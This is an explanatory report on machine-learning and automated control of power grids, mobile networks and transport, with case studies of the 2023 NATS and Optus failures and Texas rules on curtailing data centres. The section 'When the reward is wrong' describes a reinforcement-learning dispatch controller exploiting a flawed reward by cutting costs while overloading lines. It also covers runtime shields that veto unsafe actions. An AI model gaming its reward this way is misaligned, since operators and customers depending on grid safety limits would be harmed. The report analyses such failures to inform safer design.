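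Developers can also penalise a network during training for breaking limits, but the evidence for this is mixed. Li and colleagues trained a network on a 30-bus grid and tested it on an unfamiliar 57-bus grid. Penalties reduced its measure of broken limits from 2.060 to 0.230 but did not make its predictions more accurate. In Liu and colleagues' heavy-load test, networks trained with penalties broke the limits about as badly as one trained without them, because the penalties reflected the old limits. Penalties can make a network break limits less, but they do not guarantee a safe answer, and Li and colleagues say that safety-critical dispatch needs stronger guarantees.

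Repair can also fail if the grid has too few controls left to adjust. *UNION* (2026) describes a learned AC-OPF method with a repair step and tests it on line and generator outages that were not in its training data. On two grids with more than 4,000 buses each, every repaired dispatch met the limits, at a cost less than 1% above the reference. On the smaller 57-bus and 118-bus grids, some repaired dispatches still violated the limits. The 57-bus grid has only seven generator voltages to adjust, which were not always enough to correct the last small voltage errors.

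### Teaching a controller to cut load

Load shedding often has to happen faster than dispatch. Traditional schemes save time by fixing in advance which customers to disconnect, but a fixed choice does not suit every emergency. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) simulated separate attacks on a 14-bus grid and found that cutting the load at the same bus affected the grid differently. An optimiser can tailor the cuts to the situation, but a detailed one in *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) needed about 252 seconds to solve one case, by which time the emergency would be over.

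Reinforcement learning does the slow computation in advance, by training a program called a controller, or agent, on a simulated grid. The controller repeatedly observes the grid, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many practice runs, it learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. Developers have to supply a way to score the results, but not the right answers. A simulator can also produce thousands of examples of the kind of emergency that a real grid might experience once in a decade.

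Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to a problem with air conditioners, whose motors can stall after a short circuit and hold the voltage down for several seconds. The team, mostly from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used a 39-bus test grid in which air conditioners made up half the load at three buses.

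Every tenth of a second, the controller received 11 measurements, which covered voltages at several points and the share of load still connected at the three buses. It used the last ten sets of measurements, so it could tell whether the voltage was rising or falling. At each bus, it could either do nothing or cut 20% of the original load, which gave it eight combinations. It had no control over any other customers.

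The voltage had to recover to 80% of its normal level within 0.33 seconds of the end of the fault, 90% within 0.5 seconds and 95% within 1.5 seconds. The reward at each step was:

- −1,000 if any voltage was still below 95% more than four seconds after the fault ended
- otherwise, −260 × (total voltage shortfall) − 150 × (load cut) − 3 for an invalid action, such as trying to cut load that was already off

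A neural network estimated the total future reward, Q, of each of the eight combinations, and the controller took the one with the highest estimate. After each step, the training program compared the estimate with a target:

target = reward just received + γ × highest Q in the next situation

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The program adjusted the network to bring its estimate closer to the target. At first the controller acted at random to discover what worked, but by the end of training only 2% of its actions were random. Training took 1.2 million steps and 21 hours on one workstation.

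### How well the controllers perform

Huang and colleagues tested the controller on 960 new scenarios. In training, short circuits had occurred at only three buses and lasted up to 0.08 seconds. In the tests, they occurred at 30 buses and lasted up to 0.1 seconds, with the load between 80% and 120% of its original level. In half of the scenarios, the air conditioners' stalling characteristics also differed by 10% from those in training.

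The learned controller scored higher than conventional relays in 92% of the 462 scenarios that required load shedding. These relays cut load in steps when the local voltage is low, without coordination between substations. Huang and colleagues also compared the controller with model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of the grid to predict and optimise the effect of each cut. The learned controller did better in only 57% of cases when that model was accurate, but in 91% when the air-conditioner data was 10% off. It needed an average of 0.13 seconds of computing time for an eight-second event, compared with almost 24 seconds for model predictive control.

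These are good results, but the scoring favoured the learned controller. Huang and colleagues compared the methods by the reward they had trained the controller to maximise, which the relays were not designed for. They also counted how often each method won, but for an emergency system it is at least as important to know how badly a method does when it loses. The tests varied the load and the faults, but not the layout of the grid.

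The voltage has to recover to 80% within a third of a second, so Huang and colleagues seem optimistic in suggesting that the controller's speed would let operators verify its actions when necessary.

More recent controllers mostly adjust generators or the flow of power instead of disconnecting customers. The closest successor, *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), uses several cooperating controllers to steady the generators after a fault in a simulation of the same 39-bus grid. The controllers stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, which covered five faults from training and three new ones. Compared with a centralised baseline, they took 72% less time on average and used between a seventh and a fourteenth of the control power. Three new faults are too few to show how the controllers would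 handle the variety of faults on a real grid.

A learned controller can also fail quickly after an unexpected fault. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), researchers disconnected a line on a 14-bus grid while the controller was running. Over 20 test runs, an ordinary learned controller lasted about 50 of 200 steps on average. With a shield, a runtime monitor that vetoes unsafe actions, it lasted 158 steps, but the shield intervened about 24 times per run. A hierarchical controller with the same kind of shield lasted all 200 steps and needed only one veto in every four runs. The frequent vetoes of the ordinary controller's actions suggest that it had not learned to operate the grid safely.

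The choice of baseline can make a learned controller look better than it is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) reports that a learned generator controller succeeded in 97.8% of simulated runs on a 118-bus grid. Random generator settings succeeded in 51.7% of runs, and running every generator at half power succeeded in 97.0%.

### When the reward is wrong

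A controller trained by reinforcement learning learns to maximize its reward, even when the reward contains mistakes. This seems to have happened in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where they trained a dispatch controller on a 30-bus grid with a reward that counted both generation costs and broken limits. Its dispatches cost 24.5% less than the optimum, but the worst line was 33% over its limit on average. One likely reason is that the reward averaged the overloads across lines. If one of the grid's 41 lines is 33% over its limit, the average rises by less than one percentage point, so the savings could easily outweigh the penalty.

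A load-shedding controller can learn to cut too much in a similar way. Suppose that after a certain fault, cutting 100 megawatts always restores the voltage, but the voltage would recover without a cut in four cases out of five. This example uses Huang and colleagues' weights, counts 100 megawatts as one unit of load, applies the 1,000-point penalty once if the voltage fails to recover, and ignores the smaller voltage term. The penalty for cutting is then 150 points every time, while the penalty for waiting is 1,000 points in one case out of five, or 200 on average. The controller therefore learns to cut every time, and customers lose power unnecessarily in four cases out of five.

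That may still be the right policy if a failed recovery would black out a city. But how readily the controller cuts supply depends on the penalty its designers chose. With a penalty of 1,000 points, it cuts whenever the risk of failure is above 15%. If the designers raise the penalty to 10,000 to be safe, it cuts at a risk of 1.5%. If they lower it to 100, it never cuts, even when failure is certain. Huang and colleagues chose their weights partly by trial and error, and they describe this tuning as a known challenge.

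Some designers deliberately favour cutting too much. *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller that pays customers to use less power. Its reward deducts 15 points for each unit of reduction it fails to obtain, but only 0.5 points for each unit too many. By the same rule that links penalties to quantiles in demand forecasting, these two terms alone would lead it to aim for a reduction that is large enough about 97% of the time (15 / 15.5). These weights would be much harder to defend in a system that disconnects people without asking than in one where customers have agreed to take part and are paid.

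A reward can also lead a controller to disconnect the same people every time. Suppose a grid has 12 similar emergencies in a year, and the operator can resolve each one by cutting 20 megawatts in neighbourhood A, 22 in B or 24 in C. The amounts differ only because of where the neighbourhoods are on the grid. If the controller loses 1.5 points per megawatt cut, it loses 30 points for cutting A, 33 for B and 36 for C. It therefore cuts A all 12 times, even if many residents there depend on electrical medical equipment.

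The designers could add a penalty of 5 points for each previous cut in the same neighbourhood. The table shows the results of this penalty and of a strict rotation.

| | Cuts in A | Cuts in B | Cuts in C | Total load cut over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 12 | 0 | 0 | 240 MW |
| With a penalty for repeated cuts | 5 | 4 | 3 | 260 MW |
| Strict rotation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 264 MW |

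Sharing the cuts more evenly means cutting 8% to 10% more load in total. *Fair Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for PV Active Control in LV Distribution Networks* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for a controller that limited the output of customers' solar panels. Spreading the limits more fairly wasted more solar power overall, and the results depended heavily on the weights.

Changing the reward is not enough if the controller has no record of earlier cuts. Huang and colleagues' controller used only the last second of measurements, and every practice run started afresh, so no reward could have taught it to rotate cuts among neighbourhoods over a year. A designer who wants fair cuts has to include each neighbourhood's history of cuts in the controller's inputs, or use a separate program to decide which neighbourhood to cut off next.

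Another option is to write fairness into a conventional optimisation problem and use machine learning only to solve it faster. In *Machine Learning for Fairness-Aware Load Shedding*, Zhou, Severino and colleagues (2024) trained a model to identify which constraints would determine the answer, which reduced the computing time to milliseconds. This approach has the advantage that a regulator can read the rule for sharing the power cuts, unlike a rule that a controller has learned from its rewards.

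### From simulation to the control room

None of these controllers has run a real grid. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) describes the use of deep reinforcement learning in real control rooms as "virtually non-existent", and gives the risk of trial-and-error learning on critical infrastructure as one reason. Training in a simulator avoids that risk, but the simulator never matches the real grid exactly, and Huang and colleagues list this gap among the unsolved problems.

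PNNL's follow-up project probably came closest to practical use. It ran from 2019 to 2022 with partners including Google and the western US utility PacifiCorp, which supplied about 1,000 snapshots from its grid management system. PNNL's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023) reports that the team tested its controllers on a model of a real grid with about 20,000 buses and connected them to a commercial monitoring tool. Using PacifiCorp's models and data, the team measured a response about 20% faster than current industrial practice and a 70% improvement in the amount of generation that had to be disconnected. It also built a hybrid version that switches between learned and rule-based control depending on the state of the grid, which is sensible because the learned part does not have to handle every emergency. But the report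 describes no live control of a grid and lists no follow-on funding.

Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021) draw on decades of control-room experience in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*. They write that a new tool must be accurate, clear and available around the clock, and that staff must be able to take manual control if it malfunctions. Even some researchers who want more AI in control rooms would not give it direct control. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, propose an assistant like the one in Kroposki's example. It would simulate possible actions before recommending one, but it could not carry out its recommendations, partly because it is not legally accountable for them.

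## Learned allocation of bandwidth and transport capacity

Learned control is less risky to try out in a mobile network than in a power grid, because a wrong decision usually just slows some phones for a few minutes. Mobile operators can use forecasts to share out radio capacity and switch off unneeded equipment. In air traffic and on railways, forecasts help limit how many flights or trains can run, while learned assistants are still being tested.

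### Sharing radio capacity and switching off cells

A mobile mast usually serves three sectors, each covering about a third of the area around it. The operator transmits on several frequencies in each sector, and engineers call one frequency in one sector a cell. A cell's capacity consists of small units of frequency and time called resource blocks, which a scheduler assigns to phones many times a second.

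Operators can also reserve some of the blocks for one group of users, which is called a network slice. Suppose a cell has 100 blocks and the operator reserves 35 for ambulance crews, who are forecast to need 30. If the crews need 50, their video links slow down unless other users are leaving enough blocks idle and the scheduler can lend those blocks to the crews.

Forecasts can also save energy, because many cells are almost empty at night. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (2026) describes the usual rule-based method, in which coverage cells are always on and capacity cells can sleep. A capacity cell goes to sleep when the share of its blocks in use falls below a threshold. It carries no traffic while asleep, so the system cannot use its load to tell when users need it again. Instead, the system wakes it when the load on the coverage cell passes a second threshold.

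A learned model can replace these thresholds with a prediction. Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints*, tested one on a month of a European operator's data from 70 5G cells at 24 urban sites. Every 15 minutes, the model used the last two and a half hours of load on a 5G cell and the 4G cells beside it to predict whether the 5G cell could be off for the next 15 minutes, with its phones moved to 4G. The operator chose the minimum speed that users should still get and the share of wrong switch-offs it would tolerate.

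Reiss and colleagues produced the correct answers for training with an "oracle", a program that worked from the actual loads. For each period, it estimated how fast the average user's connection would have been if the 4G cells had also carried the 5G traffic. They trained the model on the first two weeks of these answers, used the third week to decide how cautious it should be, and tested it on the fourth.

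The model outputs the probability that the cell will be needed, and the cell stays on if this probability reaches a set threshold. With a minimum speed of 5 megabits per second and a 3% tolerance for wrong switch-offs, the threshold was a probability of only 3%. An operator can change the threshold at any time without retraining the model.

In the test week, the model achieved 63% to 96% of the oracle's energy savings, depending on the settings. The table gives the oracle's result and the model's estimated savings for a national network of 5,000 such cells.

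| Minimum speed | Share of the week the oracle could switch cells off | Model's yearly saving, 10% tolerance | Model's yearly saving, 3% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Mbps | 78.1% | 16.5 GWh | 11.1 GWh |
| 15 Mbps | 52.7% | 10.9 GWh | 7.9 GWh |
| 25 Mbps | 27.3% | 5.3 GWh | 4.1 GWh |

These savings are upper limits, because the operator had no data on the extra energy that the 4G cells would use. In several cases, the model also made more wrong switch-offs than the operator's settings allowed, although Reiss and colleagues write in their conclusion that it met the limits. They attribute the excess errors to changing traffic and only two weeks of training data, and they plan to automate a weekly adjustment of the threshold. The test used only recorded data, so no real user lost any speed.

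The 10% tolerance is looser than it sounds. With a minimum speed of 15 megabits per second, a typical 5G cell was needed for about 80 hours a week, so users could get less than the minimum for about eight of those hours. A 3% tolerance would reduce that to about two and a half hours. By the team's estimates, the stricter setting would cost the operator €290,000 a year in lost savings across 5,000 cells, or about €58 per cell. That seems a small price for cutting the permitted slow service by about five and a half hours a week.

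The best setting also differs from place to place. An earlier analysis by the same team, *Quantifying the Energy-Saving and QoS Trade-Off in Traffic Offloading* (2026), advises against one fixed strategy for a whole network, because the chances to switch off depended on each cell's location and the 4G frequencies available there.

### When the traffic forecast is too low

Suppose a train breaks down at 11 p.m. and leaves several hundred people at a suburban station where mobile traffic is normally light by then. The model has predicted light traffic for 15 minutes, so the 5G cell is off. When the passengers take out their phones, they all share the 4G cells, and each phone gets fewer resource blocks. Web pages load slowly, and some calls may fail.

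As with electricity meters in a blackout, the operator's records may not show how large the mistake was. The sleeping cell's load is zero, and the 4G cells' load cannot exceed 100%, however many people are waiting. A model retrained on those records could switch the cell off again.

According to *Two-Phase Cell Switching in 6G vHetNets* (2026), many studies of cell switching avoid this problem by assuming that the controller knows the exact load of every cell, including the sleeping ones. Researchers have since tried to estimate the load of sleeping cells. *Enhancing Sustainability in HAPS-Assisted 6G Networks* (2025) reports average errors of less than 1% on data from Milan, using nearby cells in one method and past traffic in another. It leaves the effect of the remaining errors on switching decisions to future research. As with load forecasts, a low average error could still hide large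 errors when a crowd gathers unexpectedly.

In the design by Reiss and colleagues, the passengers could wait up to 15 minutes for the next decision. An operator could shorten the wait by keeping the old wake-up rule as a runtime monitor, so that a busy coverage cell wakes its neighbour whatever the model has predicted.

### Controllers with conflicting goals

A mobile network can run several automatic controllers at once. O-RAN, a set of open standards for radio networks, lets an operator install small control programs called xApps. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) considers four common xApps. One adjusts the handover of moving phones between cells to prevent dropped connections, and another spreads phones across cells to balance the load. A third tunes transmission power, and the fourth switches off lightly used cells.

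The load balancer and the energy saver can easily work against each other. Suppose two cells of equal size, A and B, together carry traffic equal to 36% of one cell's capacity. The energy saver puts B to sleep when B's load is below 20% and wakes it when A's load is above 30%. The load balancer gives each cell 18%, so B goes to sleep. A then carries the full 36%, so B wakes, the load balancer splits the traffic again, and B goes back to sleep. Phones keep changing cells even though both programs are working as designed.

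Engineers can prevent this loop by setting the wake-up threshold to at least twice the sleep threshold. If B sleeps below 20% and wakes above 40%, A can always carry the combined load without waking B. Engineers can work this out because both thresholds are written down, but two learned controllers may have no thresholds to compare, so engineers have to look for loops by running the controllers together.

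Direct conflicts, in which two programs try to change the same setting, are the easiest to detect. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) describes a testbed where two xApps allocated resource blocks to the same slice. The system compared their commands and always rejected those from the lower-priority program. In the loop between A and B, the programs change different settings, so a check for commands to the same setting would miss the conflict. It would also miss an example in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025), where one program switches off radio units to save energy while another seeks capacity for heavy users.

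Stepping in has costs of its own, because it can block a useful action. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage* therefore weighs each conflict before deciding whether to act. In simplified form, the calculation is:

net benefit = (loss if the conflict continues − loss that remains after stepping in) − cost of stepping in

If the result is positive, the system can cancel the action or look for a fair compromise between the two goals. There is still little evidence for any of these methods. The earlier work surveyed in *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) consists mostly of simulations and analytical examples, along with testbeds that had one or three phones. A city network has thousands of cells, and conflicts can spread between neighbouring cells in ways that these small tests cannot reproduce.

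### How predicted demand limits flights and trains

Air traffic managers compare the number of aircraft they expect in a block of airspace with the number that controllers can handle. The expected number comes largely from airlines' flight plans, which give each aircraft's route and speed. If plans show 48 aircraft entering a block in an hour and the limit is 40, managers delay some of the take-offs. In Europe, national air traffic services agree the limit with Eurocontrol, which coordinates traffic across the continent. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), managers cannot use these limits to hold back aircraft that are already in the air or that depart from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions.

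If the forecast of air traffic is too low, too many aircraft take off, and controllers have to slow them down, reroute them or make them circle. If it is too high, passengers wait at the gate unnecessarily. A learned model could improve the forecast by predicting late departures or the effect of storms, which flight plans do not include.

On railways, the signals limit how many trains a line can carry. If trains have to be at least three minutes apart, no more than 20 can pass in an hour. Planners use forecasts of passenger numbers to decide which services get those 20 places and how long the trains should be, usually months in advance. If they underestimate demand, platforms fill up, boarding takes longer, and each late train delays the ones behind it. When something goes wrong on the day, dispatchers decide which trains to hold and which to let through. They may have only minutes to choose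 among a very large number of combinations, so researchers are interested in giving them an AI assistant.

### AI4REALNET's assistants

AI4REALNET is an EU research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to AI4REALNET's *AI for Real-World Network Operation*. Its researchers use the simulators Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

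*AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research website, covers work up to September 2025. By then, the team had built a tool that gives operators recommendations, an overview of the situation and indicators such as how robust each option is. "What-if" displays help operators understand the choices. These assistants recommend actions and leave a person to carry them out.

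For railways, the team used reinforcement learning to train agents, some of which divide the problem among themselves. For air traffic, it worked on dividing the sky into sectors, each managed by one group of controllers. A program generates possible divisions, a person steers the search towards the ones they prefer, and the program produces new versions from those. People have more influence this way than they would with a single finished recommendation, because they can change the goals as well as accept or reject the answer.

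The team has defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance indicators. Other programs disturb the simulated networks with equipment failures and cyberattacks, and the test plans include measuring operators' workload and trust. CORDIS reports that one agent, trained to imitate good decisions, outperformed agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, but gives no figures. The project has so far published a careful plan for testing such assistants but little evidence of how well they work. One of the three arrangements it is studying is full control by AI.

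### The UK air traffic failure

Two failures of automation that used no learned model show how hard it can be to stop an automated system safely. In the first, on 28 August 2023, the software that prepares flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers shut itself down.

The software received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and searched it for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It selected a waypoint with the code DVL, which stands for Deauville in France. The DVL in the airline's original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. It treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself so that no false information could reach the controllers. A backup system took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself, all in about 20 seconds.

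Controllers still had flight data for the next four hours, but staff had to update it manually as aircraft changed speed or route. Staff could process about 60 plans an hour, while the software could process about 800 in a busy period. Air traffic managers therefore limited traffic through UK airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11 a.m., 60 from 12:20 p.m. and 30 from 1 p.m. The Civil Aviation Authority review found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

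The repair took hours because each time engineers reconnected the software, a message system sent it the same plan and it stopped again. They called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and its staff found the solution in about half an hour.

NATS, the company that runs the service, defended stopping everything as the safest choice because the software could not determine whether one plan was bad or many. The review panel thought the designers should have found a way to set the bad plan aside and carry on. The panel has the better case, at least for the backup, because a plan that has just stopped one system should not go straight to another running identical software. The manufacturer agreed with this point in hindsight. A backup copy of a learned model would have the same weakness, since an input that causes an error in the original will also cause one in the copy.

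NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, to replace 80% of the software's capacity manually during the busiest seven months. It also expected them to make more errors. The panel accepted that hiring them was not justified.

### The Optus outage

The second failure began at 4:05 a.m. on 8 November 2023, when the Australian telecoms company Optus lost its entire network. Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage* describes how a change in routing information exceeded a preset safety limit on about 90 routers. Each router disconnected itself, and because they all had the same failsafe, the spare routes failed with the main ones. The chief executive told a Senate committee that staff had not known about the failsafe.

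The outage affected an estimated 10.2 million subscribers and lasted until the afternoon. Trains in Melbourne stopped for an hour because drivers could not talk to the control centre. More seriously, at least 2,697 calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number, failed to connect, although Optus had first put the number at 229.

These calls should have gone through on other networks, because a phone that cannot reach its own network can "camp on" to a rival's to make an emergency call. Optus's 4G and 5G masts shut down automatically when they lost contact with the core of the network, but some 3G masts kept transmitting even though they could not carry calls. Some phones probably stayed connected to those masts and did not search for another network. The Australian Government (2024) has since agreed to require operators to power down, or "wilt", masts that lose contact with the core.

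Unlike a parked aircraft, a stopped phone network is not in a safe state, because somebody may need to call an ambulance. The routers' failsafe protected the routers, but the service would have been in a safe state only if emergency calls still got through. A mast that has lost its core network is in a safe state when it is switched off completely, provided another network covers the area. If there is no other network, switching off leaves people with no way to call for help, so an operator that lets a learned model put cells to sleep should keep the coverage cells out of the model's control.

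Even a rule for switching off masts would not prevent every failure. On 18 September 2025, Optus had another outage during an upgrade. RNZ (2025) reported that ordinary calls connected by another route, but emergency calls did not. Few people in an emergency will wait 40 to 60 seconds on a silent line, but an independent review found that many phones could take that long to camp on to another network, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*.

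The Optus outage lasted about 14 hours. *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* (George, The Point) reports that it may have affected 605 emergency calls, 455 of which apparently never connected. Optus linked the outage to two deaths, which coroners are still investigating. In July 2026 the regulator took the company to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of the emergency call rules (The Business Times' *Australian regulator commences court proceedings against Singtel’s Optus* (2026)). Operators evidently need to test emergency calls separately, because ordinary calls can keep working while emergency calls fail.

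### Who may order a communications shutdown

Governments sometimes cut communications on purpose. In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close radio stations in a proclaimed national emergency, and wired networks during a war or threat of war. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) reports that Uganda's communications regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access two days before the presidential election of January 2026. The regulator reportedly justified the order as a way to curb misinformation and electoral fraud. Full service returned 13 days later, on 26 January.

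Such orders are common. The campaign group Access Now counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most on record, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone research examines growing trend of deliberate internet restrictions*.

An internet shutdown can be most dangerous when the government has the strongest security argument for it. Internet traffic in Iran fell by 98% on 28 February 2026, after strikes by the United States and Israel. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes how the blackout kept civilians from learning where strikes were taking place and how to reach medical care safely.

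## Emergency powers to cut electricity supply

Grid operators normally try milder measures from a written list before they disconnect anyone. Control-room staff order most of these measures, and utilities carry them out. When an emergency develops too fast for anyone to give an order, relays disconnect customers automatically.

### From public appeals to rotating outages

North American grid operators grade power shortages using three levels of Energy Emergency Alert (EEA), defined by NERC, which writes the continent's mandatory reliability standards. At EEA 1, an operator expects to need every available plant. At EEA 2, it is getting customers to use less. At EEA 3, it is cutting off customers who have not agreed to interruptions, or is about to.

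PJM (2026) lists its steps in an emergency manual. A day or more ahead, it issues alerts so that the owners of plants and power lines can postpone maintenance. On the day, it calls on customers with contracts to reduce their use, and it may ask the public to save power. If the federal government has authorised it, PJM can then have data centres switch to their backup generators. Utilities next lower the voltage by a few per cent so that heaters and lights draw less power, and load shedding is the last step.

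| Measure | Who orders it | Who carries it out | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid demand reduction | PJM | Customers under contract | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| Public appeal | PJM and utilities | Anyone willing | No deadline |
| Data centres to backup power | PJM, under a federal order | Utilities and the sites | 15 minutes |
| Voltage reduction | PJM | Utilities | 30 minutes |
| Load shedding by hand | PJM | Utilities | 5 minutes |
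| Load shedding by relay | Nobody | Relays | A fraction of a second |

Dispatchers can change the order of these steps or take several at once. PJM's authority comes from an operating agreement that obliges members to follow all its directives in an emergency. But the utilities control the switches, so PJM tells each one how many megawatts to cut and the utility chooses the circuits. If all zones of the grid are short, each cuts in proportion to its shortage. Otherwise, only the zones that are short have to cut.

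Utilities usually rotate the cuts so that customers share them. They open the breakers on one group of neighbourhood circuits, close them after a set time and move on to the next group. Many household meters also have remote switches, but opening a breaker is quicker than switching off thousands of homes one by one. If a utility has to cut 5% of its load, and circuits carrying 60% of the load are in the rota, there are 12 groups. With each group off for 30 minutes at a time, each loses power for 30 minutes in every six hours.

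The other 40% might include circuits that serve hospitals and circuits fitted with automatic relays. PJM tells utilities to keep the overlap between manual and automatic cuts small, because a relay can't relieve the grid by disconnecting a circuit that is already off.

### How fast the frequency changes

Automatic relays respond to the grid's frequency. An equation links its rate of change to the gap between generation and load and to the energy stored in the grid's spinning rotors:

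rate of frequency change = f₀ × (generation − load) / (2 × E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, 60 hertz in North America, and E is the energy stored in the rotors at that frequency, in megawatt-seconds. The formula has a factor of 2 because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

Suppose a grid has 150,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy and suddenly loses 2,500 megawatts of generation. The frequency starts to fall at 60 × 2,500 / (2 × 150,000) = 0.5 hertz per second. At that rate, it would reach 59.7 hertz, where relays cut off ERCOT's contracted customers, in 0.6 seconds, and 59.3 hertz, where relays in Texas start to disconnect everyone else, in 1.4 seconds. The real fall would be slower, because batteries and plant governors respond and motors draw less power as they slow down. Even so, no dispatcher could assess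 the situation and call a utility before the relays acted.

Losing load has the opposite effect. If data centres drawing 1,500 megawatts disconnect from the same grid at once, the frequency starts to rise at 60 × 1,500 / 300,000, or 0.3 hertz per second, and would reach 60.6 hertz in two seconds if nothing responded. *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power, which took about 3% of demand off PJM's grid. *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Texas regulators approved rules that month on ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance, for large computing sites.

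The second example also shows why relays cut load in stages. If they cut 4,000 megawatts to correct a shortfall of 2,500, the surplus of 1,500 would push the frequency up as quickly as the data centres did. The Texas relays disconnect a small share of the load at 59.3 hertz and more at lower frequencies, until they have cut about a quarter of the load at 58.5. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, the frequency fell almost to 59.3 hertz before ERCOT's staff ordered manual cuts that raised it again.

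### Texas Senate Bill 6

During Winter Storm Uri, millions of Texan households lost power while some nearby industrial sites kept theirs. At least 246 people died in the storm. Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, is partly a response. According to Utility Dive, the law lets utilities that are shedding load disconnect sites of 75 megawatts or more, and it requires sites that large to have shutoff equipment before they connect to the grid.

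The requirement applies only to non-critical customers served at transmission voltage who connect after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation*, so data centres already running are outside it. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that a customer counts as critical if losing power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition at its own site. A data centre that runs software for hospitals or emergency services could therefore still lose power, because the danger would be elsewhere. Some analysts worried that developers would build just under the 75-megawatt threshold, although the state's Public Utility Commission can lower it.

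Under this power, ERCOT instructs the utility to disconnect a data centre. News reports call the power a "kill switch", which wrongly suggests that ERCOT can turn off the data centre itself.

ERCOT also has a milder option under the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6* (2025), a House committee's version of the bill. ERCOT can have a utility require a large customer to run its backup generators or use less power, but only after using all its market services except those that stabilise frequency. This option does not allow a site to break emissions limits.

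Developers lobbied for 24 hours' notice before any cut-off, but the 24-hour notice in the law applies to a separate programme that pays large customers to cut back voluntarily. Grid operators can't wait a day to shed load, so a data centre that needs a long time to shut down safely has to rely on its own batteries and generators.

The commission has finished only some of the rules it needs to carry out the law. The rule for data centres that share a site with a power plant is in force, and the commission adopted connection standards for large loads in September 2026. According to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026), the commission dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power. In *SB 6 Implementation Shaping Data Center Future in Texas*, written in late 2025, Perkins Coie expected a large-load forecasting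 rule in early 2026 and a rule for the voluntary programme later that year. According to Lloyd Gosselink's *Now What?*, the voluntary programme's rule was still unfinished in spring 2026, and respondents had reached little consensus on how to change transmission charges.

### Two data centres and one wind farm

In July 2026, the commission decided its first case on data centres that share a site with a power plant. A developer wanted to connect a planned 260-megawatt AI data centre, Crusoe Load Two, behind the same grid connection as the 265.5-megawatt Goodnight wind farm. A similar-sized data centre, Crusoe Load One, already had permission to use that connection, provided it could shut down within 30 minutes in an emergency.

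The developers argued that the law was meant only to make up for the generation that a data centre takes away from the grid. Load One's obligation already matched the wind farm's full capacity, so they said that requiring Load Two to shut down as well would count the same wind farm twice. ERCOT replied that, under that reading, developers could pair a huge data centre with a token generator and exempt most of the load from emergency shutdowns.

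The commission sided with ERCOT and ruled that the paired generator's capacity does not cap the curtailment. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 megawatts and the two data centres are drawing 525. They use all the wind power and take another 325 megawatts from the grid. If only Load One shuts down, Load Two still uses all the wind power and takes 60 megawatts from the grid. If both shut down, the grid gets the full 200 megawatts. The commission's reasoning seems sound, since the wind farm can't supply other customers while either data centre is using its output.

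*PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm White & Case, lists the other conditions. Load Two must disconnect fully within 30 minutes of an instruction, without compensation, and it can't join any paid scheme for reducing demand. ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' notice, but only "when practicable". Crusoe had warned that such fast shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the company accepted in exchange for a faster connection. The owners must apply for a review of the conditions three to five years after the order.

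### Federal orders to use backup generators

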